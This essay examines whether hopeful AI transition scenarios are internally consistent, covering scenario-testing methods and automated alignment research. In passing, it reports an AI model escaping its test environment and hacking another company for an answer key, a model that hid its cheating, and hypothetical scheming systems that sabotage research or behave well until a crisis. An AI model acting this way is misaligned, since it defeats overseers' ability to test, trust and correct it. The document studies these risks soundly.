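# Do Optimistic Stories About the Transition to Advanced AI Hold Together?

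## Stories in which the arrival of advanced AI goes well

A transition story is a step-by-step account of how the world gets from today's AI to AI far more capable than people. Some of these stories end in catastrophe. In others, people come through safely, keep a say over their future and share in enormous new wealth. Every hopeful story has preconditions, which are things that must be true for it to end as told. For example, a technical problem may need to have a solution, or two governments may need to reach an agreement and keep it. A story can fail even if each precondition looks reasonable on its own, because the preconditions may be unable to hold in the same world. Readers can miss this because they tend to judge preconditions one at a time.

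A few terms come up in nearly all of these stories. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on data and rewards instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and then have to find out how the trained system behaves. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, so years of progress might fit into months. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Governments can count compute more easily than any other part of AI, because the strongest systems need huge amounts of it in buildings that are difficult to hide.

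As of December 2026, nobody has built superintelligence, but AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. He also discussed an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answer key. Methods for aligning and monitoring such systems exist but are imperfect.

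### From failure to success

In March 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, an essay describing two AI failures less dramatic than the malicious machine of films. In the first, "going out with a whimper", AI makes institutions much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People fix these problems for a while, until the system grows too complex for human reasoning to correct. In the second, "going out with a bang", training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Because performing well is a way to gain influence, these systems score well in training, and tests that reward good behaviour do not remove them. They behave well only until a crisis makes recovery impossible.

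Three years later, Marius Hobbhahn and four colleagues responded with "What success looks like" (2022), which sketches six ways the transition could go well and sorts them by whether alignment proves easy or hard. In one of the easy stories, researchers find that capable models understand human values and develop no strong drive for influence. In another, researchers still don't understand alignment, but the first very powerful system does what its operators want by luck. Hobbhahn and his colleagues thought both unlikely. For the second story to go well, the operators must also find a way to stop everyone else from deploying an unaligned system.

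If alignment is hard, a good outcome requires people to do more. Companies might layer many partial safeguards, so that a model that passes one test by deception fails another. An accident might frighten governments into regulating AI. In this story, a trading system sets off a stock market crash and a deep recession, and the new rules give researchers more time. The United States and China might agree to restrict dangerous development and inspect each other. Or one state might run an "Apollo Project", get far enough ahead that it can be cautious, and offer other countries access to its technology in exchange for restraint.

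What else a story needs depends on how hard alignment is. If it is hard, someone has to secure time for research, either by cooperating with rivals or by having a lead over them. If it is easy, there is less technical work to do, but the political question of whose intentions the AI follows remains. When a reader asked Hobbhahn and his colleagues what happens if bad actors build the first aligned system, they conceded that they had left such problems out to keep the piece short. Nobody yet knows whether alignment is hard or easy. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, another story of avoiding disaster, treats danger as likely by default under ordinary training methods "but not assured", with the outcome depending on factors such as how accurately human judges reward a model's behaviour.

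### Why people write them

Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, uses the term "theories of victory" for descriptions of how the world avoids an existential catastrophe, and notes that far less work exists on them than on threats. One reason it gives for wanting more is that planners find it easier to design a strategy that reaches a particular outcome than one that avoids a whole set of bad ones. Another is that the future of AI is hard to predict, so it makes sense to work out what would have to happen for it to go well. AI experts disagree widely, and in a long forecasting tournament, domain experts and specialist forecasters argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI without their views converging.

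Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, adds a political reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He argues that governments cannot sensibly regulate or react without knowing what they are aiming for, and that a detailed positive vision sets a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a job retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it leads and whether that outcome is better than the one in the vision.

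A story that ends in a truly great future has to establish more than one that ends only in survival. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes the two and points out that people could avoid near-term catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible. For either ending to last, the yearly risk of catastrophe has to keep falling. Convergence Analysis calculates that if the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

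Three hopeful stories recur in current proposals. The first is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work of making their more capable successors safe. The second is a coordinated slowdown, in which the United States, China and others agree to delay superintelligence and verify that everyone complies. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed version of this story. The third is defensive acceleration (d/acc), in which researchers and governments speed up technologies that protect people so that they arrive before technologies that threaten people.

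Advocates of these stories often combine them. In *AI 2040*, a slowdown gives AI systems time to do alignment research, and some of the new wealth goes into defences. Combining two stories provides a backup if either would be enough alone, but if one depends on the other, the preconditions of both must be met.

All three also assume that AI far beyond human ability will arrive fairly soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and shares that expectation, accepts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people who reject it should oppose the slowdown outright. Disagreement over this assumption affects whether the stories are needed, but doesn't settle whether they hold together.

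### Four kinds of clash

The clearest conflict is a contradiction, where two preconditions cannot both be true. For example, a story might have a developer release a model's trained parameters for anyone to copy, and a regulator later withdraw every copy from use. Either claim could be part of a sensible plan, but a writer who needs both has to give one up.

Some pairs of conditions nearly contradict each other. Mowshowitz agrees with critics of the slowdown that the case for it requires alignment to be hard enough that the world needs a deal, but tractable enough that researchers can solve it before the deal breaks down. Both conditions can hold only if the difficulty falls within a middle range. Anthropic, in a document that Convergence Analysis discusses, divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases, and a slowdown of limited length would help most in the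 intermediate one. The narrower the middle range is, the more this counts against the story, and its width depends on facts about alignment rather than on logic.

Preconditions can also come in an impossible order. Each may be achievable at some point, but one is needed before another and can't be ready by then. AI Futures Project found the clearest example in a draft of its own scenario. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had built an AI that codes better than any human. A robust agreement needed technology for checking compliance, and much of that technology did not exist yet. The group therefore added a crash programme to develop it to an earlier part of the story. This fixed the order on paper and changed what the group thought governments should do first. It also added a precondition, because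 somebody now has to fund the programme before the crisis that would make it popular.

An unexplained sacrifice is a step in a story where someone acts against their own interest for no stated reason. For example, the company leading the race might stop work for a year while its closest rival carries on, with no mention of a law, payment or fear that would make it stop. *Scenario Scrutiny* suggests finding such steps by asking "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor has already taken the actions that serve it best, given what the others are doing. States that sign a treaty while racing, for instance, will probably look for ways out of it.

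One reader objected beneath the post that governments do not behave like this, citing tariffs and export controls that seemed to follow a leader's ego more than any national interest. This is a fair description of politics, but it does not defeat the test, which allows actors to be ignorant or fail to coordinate as long as the writer states the reason. People also make sacrifices, and a story may include one if it explains why.

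The remaining problem is that a story's preconditions may be unlikely to all hold even when each one is likely. If ten independent preconditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

That calculation relies on the preconditions being independent. In general, the chance that every precondition holds is no higher than the chance of the least likely one. It is no lower than one minus the sum of the separate chances of failure, or zero if that sum is more than one. For the ten preconditions above, this leaves anything from 0 to 90 percent. The true figure depends on how the preconditions affect each other. If a frightening accident makes a treaty more likely and also brings money into safety research, the treaty and the money tend to arrive together, and the story is more likely to hold than the multiplication suggests.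 If the same accident makes governments seize their AI companies and hide the research, progress on one precondition undoes progress on another. Estimating each precondition separately, however carefully, cannot show which of these is the case.

This kind of argument is easy to abuse, because any detailed account of the future is improbable. Eli Lifland, who worked on both of the AI Futures Project's big scenarios, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that his team gave the goal they wrote for their fictional AI a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, because any specific answer was bound to be unlikely. Christiano made the same point about precise visions of catastrophe. So the multiplication should cover only what the ending depends on. If a scenario places a data centre in Mongolia and another country would do as well, the choice of Mongolia shouldn't count against the story. Alternative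 routes also make a story more likely, since a plan that works with either of two safeguards is likelier to succeed than one that needs both.

Detail also misleads in the other direction, because adding facts to a vivid story makes it feel more probable but can only lower its actual probability. *Scenario Scrutiny* points to what psychologists call the simulation heuristic, people's habit of rating events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

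### Forecast, recommendation and optimistic forecast

Whether a clash damages a story also depends on whether its author meant it as a forecast or a recommendation. A forecast describes what the author expects to happen, so critics can fairly attack it by arguing that another course of events is likelier. AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was a forecast. A recommendation describes what the author thinks people should do, so its critics need to argue that the plan would fail if tried, that nobody could carry it out, or that another plan is better. Tech Policy Press' *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* explains a planning diagram called the "futures cone". In this diagram, forecasters work in the region of probable futures, and people who make recommendations look for preferable futures that are still plausible.

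The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". The project puts the chance of its plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the project considers an unrestrained race more likely. Such low odds would be strange for the main storyline of a forecast, but they are not a serious problem for a recommendation. A doctor may advise a patient to stop smoking while expecting that he won't. Kokotajlo defended the plan in a similar way in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

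Most long transition stories, however, mix what their authors want with what they predict. Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project brought in to criticise its drafts, called *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast", and Mowshowitz accepts the label. An optimistic forecast follows a hopeful path and tries to keep everything along it realistic. Ngo complained that readers cannot easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for the sake of realism. Mowshowitz replies that a storyteller has to choose one path out of many, and that telling no stories would be worse. Both points seem right, so a critic has to separate what the authors chose from what they predicted before testing either.

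According to Hamamoto, the front page of *AI 2040* presents carrying out the plan as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. Alexander says the story follows the rule that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that benefits them. It would therefore be unfair to call the American president's decision to seek a deal an unexplained sacrifice, because *AI 2040* openly assumes that decision to show what would follow from it. The story still has to explain why China accepts the deal and why the AI companies behave as they do. Contradictions and impossible sequences of events also count against it, whoever makes the choices. Even for America, assuming one wise decision at the start does not explain why later presidents would stand by a plan that runs for more than a decade, across several presidential elections.

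## Methods for testing whether a scenario's assumptions fit together

Futures researchers help governments and companies plan for conditions that nobody can forecast, and they encountered conflicting assumptions long before anyone wrote scenarios about AI. One way they check for conflicts is to list all the assumptions in a table and compare them two at a time. They also score how strongly assumptions support or undermine each other, identify the few that a plan cannot work without, or have planners write the plan as a story.

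### Comparing every pair

General morphological analysis began in the late 1940s with the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, as Álvarez and Ritchey recount in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (2015). An analyst lists the factors that matter to a problem, then lists the states each factor could be in. Each combination of one state per factor describes a world, and the aim is to find out which of these worlds could exist.

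There are usually too many combinations of assumptions to examine one by one. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey 2022) gives the example of seven factors with six possible states each, which produce 279,936 combinations. Analysts therefore check pairs of states, a step called cross-consistency assessment. If two states cannot both hold in the same world, analysts discard every combination that contains that pair.

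The same approach works for a single story with n assumptions, which has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to judge. A story with 10 assumptions needs 45 judgements, and one with 20 needs 190. Covering all the alternatives takes more, because each pair of factors contains several pairs of states, but still far fewer than judging every combination separately. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) calculates that nine factors with four states each require 576 judgements, which are enough to sort 262,144 combinations.

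A small example shows how the sorting works. Suppose a developer either releases its model's trained parameters for anyone to run and alter (open weights) or sells access through its own servers. Society handles misuse either by having the developer cut off abusers or by relying on defences such as better software security, and those defences are either ready or not. This gives eight combinations and twelve pairs of states. Two pairs are inconsistent, because a developer cannot cut off people who run their own copies, and society cannot sensibly rely on defences that aren't ready. Each inconsistent pair rules out two combinations, leaving four. None of the four combines open weights with unready defences, although nobody judged that pair impossible.

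Open weights and defences are linked indirectly, through the way society handles misuse. Ritchey warns analysts against also marking such pairs as impossible. In the example, the extra mark would change nothing at first. But if someone later proposed another way to handle misuse, such as chips that run only licensed models, the mark would wrongly rule out open weights with unready defences before anyone had considered the proposal. Ritchey finds that beginners often make this mistake because they look for a conflict between every pair of factors.

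Analysts also need to record why they rejected a pair. Ritchey distinguishes three reasons. The first is logical contradiction. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, the option of building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted the option of giving everyone in the country shelter of the same quality. The second is practical impossibility, which rules out a disaster plan that relies on preventing earthquakes. The third is a judgement about what people ought to do. Swedish fire chiefs thought it was possible but bad policy to give rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it.

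In AI scenarios, a claim like "no democracy would let foreign inspectors into its data centres" could be either a prediction about voters or an opinion about what they should accept. Ritchey wants analysts to keep the two apart so that no one mistakes ideology for evidence. He also calls the process of checking pairs of assumptions a "garbage detector", because people who try it often discover that they disagree about what one of the terms means.

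Passing this test is only weak evidence in a story's favour. Ritchey estimates that between 1 and 10 percent of combinations usually pass, which would leave at least a thousand out of a hundred thousand. In models of the distant future, many more often pass because analysts can confidently rule out so little. Checking assumptions in pairs can also miss a conflict among three or more. For example, a government's budget might cover any two of three crash programmes but not all three, so every pair would pass even though the whole plan is unaffordable.

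### Scoring how assumptions affect each other

Two conditions can be compatible even if one undermines the other. For instance, a treaty can exist alongside public indifference to AI risk, but the indifference makes the treaty less likely to last. Cross-impact balance, a method published by the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle in 2006, takes such pressures into account. It starts from the same list of factors and states. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical study as having 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each. Experts then score how much each state promotes or restricts each state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes). They score each direction separately, because a treaty may affect public opinion differently from the way public opinion affects a treaty.

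To test a scenario, an analyst takes one factor at a time and adds up the scores that each of its possible states receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if every chosen state scores at least as high as its alternatives. Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'*, set out the rule formally. If a scenario u consists of the states u₁ to u_N, and Cᵢⱼ(uᵢ, r) is the score that state uᵢ of factor i gives to state r of factor j, then the total for state r is

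θⱼ(r) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(uᵢ, r)

and the scenario is consistent if θⱼ(uⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(r) for every factor j and every alternative state r. Ties are allowed.

An example with three factors and made-up scores shows what this adds. The factors are whether the United States and China have a deal to slow AI development, whether AI progress is slow or fast, and whether warning signs of danger are clear or unclear. A deal makes slow progress more likely, and without one the countries race. Fast progress produces clear warning signs, such as serious accidents, while slow progress produces few. Governments make a deal when the signs are clear and are unwilling to when they are not. The last row of the table is optional and adds a lasting institution that supports the deal, perhaps an inspectorate with its own budget.

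| Effect of ↓ on → | Deal | No deal | Slow | Fast | Clear signs | Unclear signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | | | +2 | −2 | | |
| No deal | | | −2 | +2 | | |
| Slow progress | | | | | −2 | +2 |
| Fast progress | | | | | +2 | −2 |
| Clear signs | +2 | −2 | | | | |
| Unclear signs | −2 | +2 | | | | |
| Lasting institution | +3 | −3 | | | | |

No pair of states here is impossible, so all eight combinations would pass a cross-consistency assessment, but without the institution none of them passes the cross-impact test. For example, supporters of a slowdown hope for the combination of a deal, slow progress and unclear signs. The deal gives slow progress +2, and slow progress gives unclear signs +2. But unclear signs give the deal −2 and no deal +2, so the deal scores lower than no deal and the combination fails. The next table lists the states that fail in each combination.

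| Combination | Failing states without the institution | Failing states with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deal, slow, clear | clear signs | clear signs |
| Deal, slow, unclear | deal | none |
| Deal, fast, clear | fast progress | fast progress |
| Deal, fast, unclear | all three | fast progress, unclear signs |
| No deal, slow, clear | all three | all three |
| No deal, slow, unclear | slow progress | no deal, slow progress |
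| No deal, fast, clear | no deal | no deal |
| No deal, fast, unclear | unclear signs | no deal, unclear signs |

Without the institution, this model never settles. Countries race, and the resulting accidents frighten governments into a deal. The deal slows progress and the accidents stop, so governments lose interest and the race resumes. With the institution, a deal scores 3 − 2 = +1 and no deal scores −1, so the only stable combination is a deal, slow progress and unclear signs.

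The result depends on how strongly the institution favors the deal. If it scored only +1 for the deal and −1 for its absence, no combination would be consistent. At +2 and −2, the deal would tie with its alternative and barely pass. The example also assumes that the institution exists, but someone has to create it, and it has to keep its budget through years in which nothing alarming happens. If unclear signs also weakened the institution, the one consistent combination could disappear.

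Scenarios that pass the consistency test can still be fragile. Kemp-Benedict and colleagues built an illustrative model of world trade, security and economic growth, in which four of 36 combinations were consistent. They then asked which of the four would survive a disturbance, such as a shift in conditions that the model leaves out. When they accepted states that scored up to three points below the best, the four merged into two pairs, because the world could easily move between the members of each pair. In the AI example, having the deal scores only two points higher than having no deal, so a disturbance of that size could end it.

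Kemp-Benedict and colleagues also describe a procedure for following what happens next, in which the analyst repeatedly switches every failing state to its highest-scoring alternative. If the deal in the example lapses briefly but the institution survives, three rounds of switching restore the deal, but the world goes through a period of fast progress in the meantime. The procedure treats this period as reversible. It might not be, because a few months of racing could be enough for someone to build superintelligence.

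A combination that fails a cross-impact test could still occur, but the pressures in the model would then change it. The test is therefore better suited to the parts of a transition story that have to last. It is a fair test of a treaty meant to hold for more than a decade, because such a treaty needs conditions that keep supporting it. It is less suited to a panic in which governments sign a treaty, since the panic needs to last only until they sign.

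The results depend on the accuracy of the scores and on the assumption that scores can be added together. Adding them treats three weak reasons for a government to leave a treaty as equal to one strong reason, which may not be how governments decide. Experts also have little history from which to learn how large the effects are for AI. The method is most useful for showing which judgement a conclusion depends on, such as the judgement about the institution's strength in the example.

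### What the method found in climate scenarios

Cross-impact balance has been tested most prominently in climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions that combined numerical models with storylines about population, technology, economic growth and politics. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the internal consistency of these storylines and compared them with a very large number of other combinations of the same elements. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon.

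Vanessa Schweizer had reached similar results in her doctoral research, summarised in her *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. The IPCC had presented its scenarios as equally plausible, but Schweizer found that some described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable conditions that the world would pass through. Some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and remained so when she altered the underlying judgements. She noted that actual emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. A few years of data cannot confirm a century-long scenario, but they suggest that the futures missing from the IPCC's set deserved attention.

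The lowest-emission scenarios, the most hopeful in the set, became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems. She recommended treating such policies as separate factors. Like the institution in the AI example, they push steadily towards a good outcome and stabilise it when the other conditions do not sustain it. A writer who leaves out such an influence has not explained why the outcome lasts.

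Schweizer's results are also a reason to test other stories besides the one already written. Careful, professional scenario writers left out futures that fitted together better than some they included. She attributes such gaps to visions of the future that resemble present trends too closely. Someone who writes a hopeful AI story might likewise find that it holds together, but that several stories with much worse outcomes hold together better.

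### Finding the assumptions that carry a plan

Comparing assumptions in pairs gives each one equal attention, even though a plan may depend on some much more than others. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning to find the assumptions that matter most. Planners first list a plan's assumptions, including the unwritten ones. They then identify the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would require substantial changes to the plan, and ask which of these could plausibly fail while the plan is running. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts, which are events that would warn them that it may be failing. They also choose shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

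For example, a plan for a slowdown relies on inspectors being able to detect AI development hidden from the parties to the agreement. A signpost might be a growing number of advanced chips that nobody can account for. Funding better detection methods would be a shaping action, and an agreed response to a discovered violation would be a hedge.

Planners often struggle to see the weaknesses of a plan they like, and colleagues may be reluctant to mention them. The psychologist Gary Klein's premortem is a short group exercise for bringing out these weaknesses. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed disastrously. Everyone separately writes down reasons for the failure, and the group then reads them out and revises the plan. Doubters don't have to argue that the project will fail, because the exercise assumes it has. A team reviewing the slowdown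 might imagine that it is 2034 and the deal has just collapsed. The premortem cannot show how likely each reason is, and team members who all think alike will probably miss the same ones.

### Writing the story out

In October 2025, while working on *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project called on people proposing AI policies to test them with scenario scrutiny. In this method, a policy's supporters try to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and see where they run into difficulty. They have to keep working out what happens next.

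Some proposals turn out to have little content. Almost everyone can support a call for democratic, multinational development of advanced AI, but a scenario has to specify who builds what and who decides. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Governments have responded to earlier waves of automation by retraining workers, but a scenario that repeats this must specify which jobs those workers will move into once AI can do the new jobs too.

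A proposal may also set a goal without covering what to do after reaching it. For example, the goal of beating China to advanced AI leaves open what the United States would do with its lead. The writer Gwern, quoted by AI Futures Project, asks whether, with a one-year lead, the United States would sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, push for a ban at the UN, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up.

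A policy may also miss the main problem. The group imagines a law in the world of *AI 2027* that makes AI companies liable for harm. In that scenario, an American company is using an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does not help the company choose between running Agent-4 and losing its lead. The group accepts that liability could be useful as part of a larger package, or in a world where the main danger is misuse. It suggests that supporters of a policy ask how much they had to change a scenario to make the policy matter.

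The other weaknesses are inconsistency and hidden optimism, which includes unexplained sacrifices. The group's question for finding such sacrifices, "Is the world in equilibrium?", resembles the cross-impact test, but it uses actors' choices instead of states and their interests instead of scores. Accidents and technical difficulties have no interests, so a writer who checks only the actors' incentives can overlook them. AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises in which each participant plays a government or company, which makes it harder for a story's author to keep a rival conveniently passive. It recommends asking "what if?" questions as well, such as what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, or if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.

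Writing a scenario as a story can expose inconsistencies that a table comparing assumptions in pairs would miss. For example, a deal and the technology for checking it look compatible as a pair, but the group found a problem with their order when it wrote its draft. A table has the advantage of covering thousands of combinations rather than one.

AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenarios have several drawbacks. A story does not show which parts its authors are confident about or which parts the plan depends on, so critics may spend their time on trivial details. Busy policymakers can take in a list of principles faster than a long narrative. Writing in detail can also make authors more confident while they are still confused about points they skipped. The group thinks the biggest danger may be getting attached to one scenario, since even the best guess about the future is unlikely to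 come true. It recommends explanatory notes, outside reviewers, and policies that would also work in other futures.

The group treats scrutiny as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder must submit when bidding for a contract. A sound blueprint doesn't guarantee the contract. The test depends a good deal on the writer's honesty, because the person judging whether a scenario is plausible is often the person who wants the policy. The group's examples of failure are its own simplified versions of other people's ideas, so they show how the test works but don't settle whether liability or retraining is worthwhile.

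### Does a detailed plan leave room to learn?

Séb Krier, an AI company employee who previously worked for the UK government, objects to planning in this much detail. He criticizes Plan A, the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040* that delays superintelligence to 2040. The AI Futures Project quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier argues that a government strategy should keep options open. In his view, a step-by-step plan for the whole economy fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. He thinks societies usually do best by muddling through, except when dealing with a few dangers such as biological threats. He also argues that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that a pause at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left the world much worse off.

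Plan A's proponents reply that it would allow more trial and error. They argue that under present conditions, companies follow the market, and there might be only a few months to try out alignment methods before people have to hand over control to AI systems. The plan would add about ten years for experiments with both AI systems and regulations. Private companies would keep working on alignment in their own ways, while regulators banned only the most obviously dangerous research. Companies would also have to publish much more of their research so that outsiders could learn from it. As for GPT-2, the plan lets developers keep building more capable systems until they approach the limit of what people can control, and only then calls for a pause.

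This answers Krier's point about learning from AI systems, provided the deal holds for those ten years. It is less convincing about the arrangements that make the learning possible. One reader commented on the reply that compulsory openness might well give policymakers more room to adjust, but is also a very large change to make at the outset, so someone could fairly say the plan fixes too much. One of the plan's defenders said in the same discussion that the plan does not depend on full openness and that looser versions would also fit. Such answers make a plan more flexible because governments then know what they can change without giving up the rest.

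Krier also says it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, and that detail can make it seem more coherent than it is. Plan A's writers disagree from experience. While writing it, they often had ideas they liked, found that these were inconsistent with another part of the plan, and had to choose. Both claims can be true. Consistency rules out many combinations, as Ritchey's figures show, but still leaves a great many to choose from. The work of making a scenario coherent is therefore a reason to trust that its parts fit together, but not a reason to think it more likely than a coherent scenario with a worse ending.

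The authors accept that events would never follow Plan A exactly. They compare it to the plans for the Normandy landings. The landings soon departed from those plans, but the Allies could not have coordinated the invasion without them. Improvising also depends on assumptions, including that mistakes will be small enough to correct and that people will notice them in time, so Krier's preferred approach would have to pass the same tests.

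## The case for letting AI systems do alignment research

Of the three hopeful stories, automated alignment research requires the least from governments, because a company can begin on its own. But people have to rely on work they did not do and may find hard to judge.

### A system good enough to help

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that researchers aim for a minimum viable product rather than a complete solution to alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Here it would be an AI system aligned well enough to help align its more capable successors, which could then help align the next generation, and so on. People would not have to work out how to align superintelligence by themselves, which they might never manage to do.

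The system would not need to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work much faster than they do and try many ideas at once. Leike also argued that judging an idea is often easier than thinking of one, so people could have the system produce a hundred proposals, or a million, and pick out the best. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that this was one of his reasons for optimism. The field had more promising projects than people to carry them out, and automation would let a company make up for the shortage of people with money and compute. Developers could also keep the system off the open internet, since alignment research doesn't require internet access.

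In response to doubts that humans can judge alignment research done by AI systems, Leike argued that if humans cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with an AI system's help, they cannot reliably pick out good proposals from human researchers either. He did see another drawback, which is that such a system might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because day-to-day alignment work resembles other AI research and a system that can do one can probably do the other. But he thought developers would automate AI research anyway.

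OpenAI made the idea official policy in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both men announced they were leaving. Leike moved to Anthropic, where researchers now describe the aim more conditionally. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) says that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces efforts to reduce its risks.

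*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as an important capability to track in their safety frameworks. This story therefore relies on an ability that the labs also watch for as a source of danger.

### Work that experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the idea more fully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the first, humans do all the research. On the second, they start by building AI systems that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and then work alongside them. Building these AI researchers should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could succeed alone, they could also succeed with AI help, and probably sooner. But humans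 might be able to build AI alignment researchers even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided.

Carlsmith cares about speed because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. If safety research still depends on a few slow humans when the explosion begins, it will probably fall behind.

The plan then depends on whether people can tell good research from bad, which is easier for some kinds of research than others. Sometimes people only need to see whether a number improved, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In ordinary science they ask more open questions, like whether a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments and mathematics help them agree. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and thinking about the far future, people can only reflect and argue, and they often disagree indefinitely.

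Much alignment research is ordinary empirical science. In one study that Carlsmith cites, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it kept cheating but hid it. Other researchers can test such a finding on other models. They can also run experiments at computer speed and examine a model's internals, while neuroscientists have only limited access to the brain. Carlsmith concludes that this empirical work should be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, where people have a good record of evaluating research.

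Other alignment research is conceptual. For example, researchers have to identify dangers from systems that nobody has built yet and judge what experiments on current models show about future ones. Carlsmith assumes that much more of this work is needed before anyone can build superintelligence safely, but he is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems to do alignment research won't require major conceptual breakthroughs. His plan is to automate empirical research first, then use huge amounts of it to find out when people can trust AI systems with conceptual research.

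Some of these experiments would test scalable oversight, which means using AI help to judge work that people cannot judge well alone. Suppose string theorists obtain a result that an AI system has never seen. Physicists from other fields, who can't evaluate string theory directly, then try to reach the same result by questioning the system or listening to two copies debate. If they succeed, the method has worked on a problem with a known answer. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps readers find them.

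Other experiments would examine the system instead of its output. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Researchers could train an AI system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. The results would help them estimate how it will behave on problems too hard to check.

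Letting AI systems do alignment research works only if they are not scheming, that is, secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. A scheming system could distort experiments, withhold its best ideas or sabotage the research. Carlsmith would rather avoid scheming systems, or detect and correct them, and considers it "quite scary" to rely on getting good research out of them.

### Convincing but wrong assessments

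An early reply to Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that he had overlooked the main problem, which is that people who choose among AI proposals by how promising they look will also reward proposals that only look promising. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, develop this worry into a detailed argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume throughout that no AI system sabotages anything.

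Bowkis and colleagues imagine a chain of AI systems that begins with Agent 0, which is not scheming. At each step, people and Agent N gather evidence about Agent N+1 and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. If researchers know they have failed to find a way to align the next system, the developers can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong.

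Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct or code runs, but many research tasks lack such clear criteria. On some of them, human judgement errs systematically. Measuring alignment is one such task, because nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal. Another such task is combining many results whose errors may be related.

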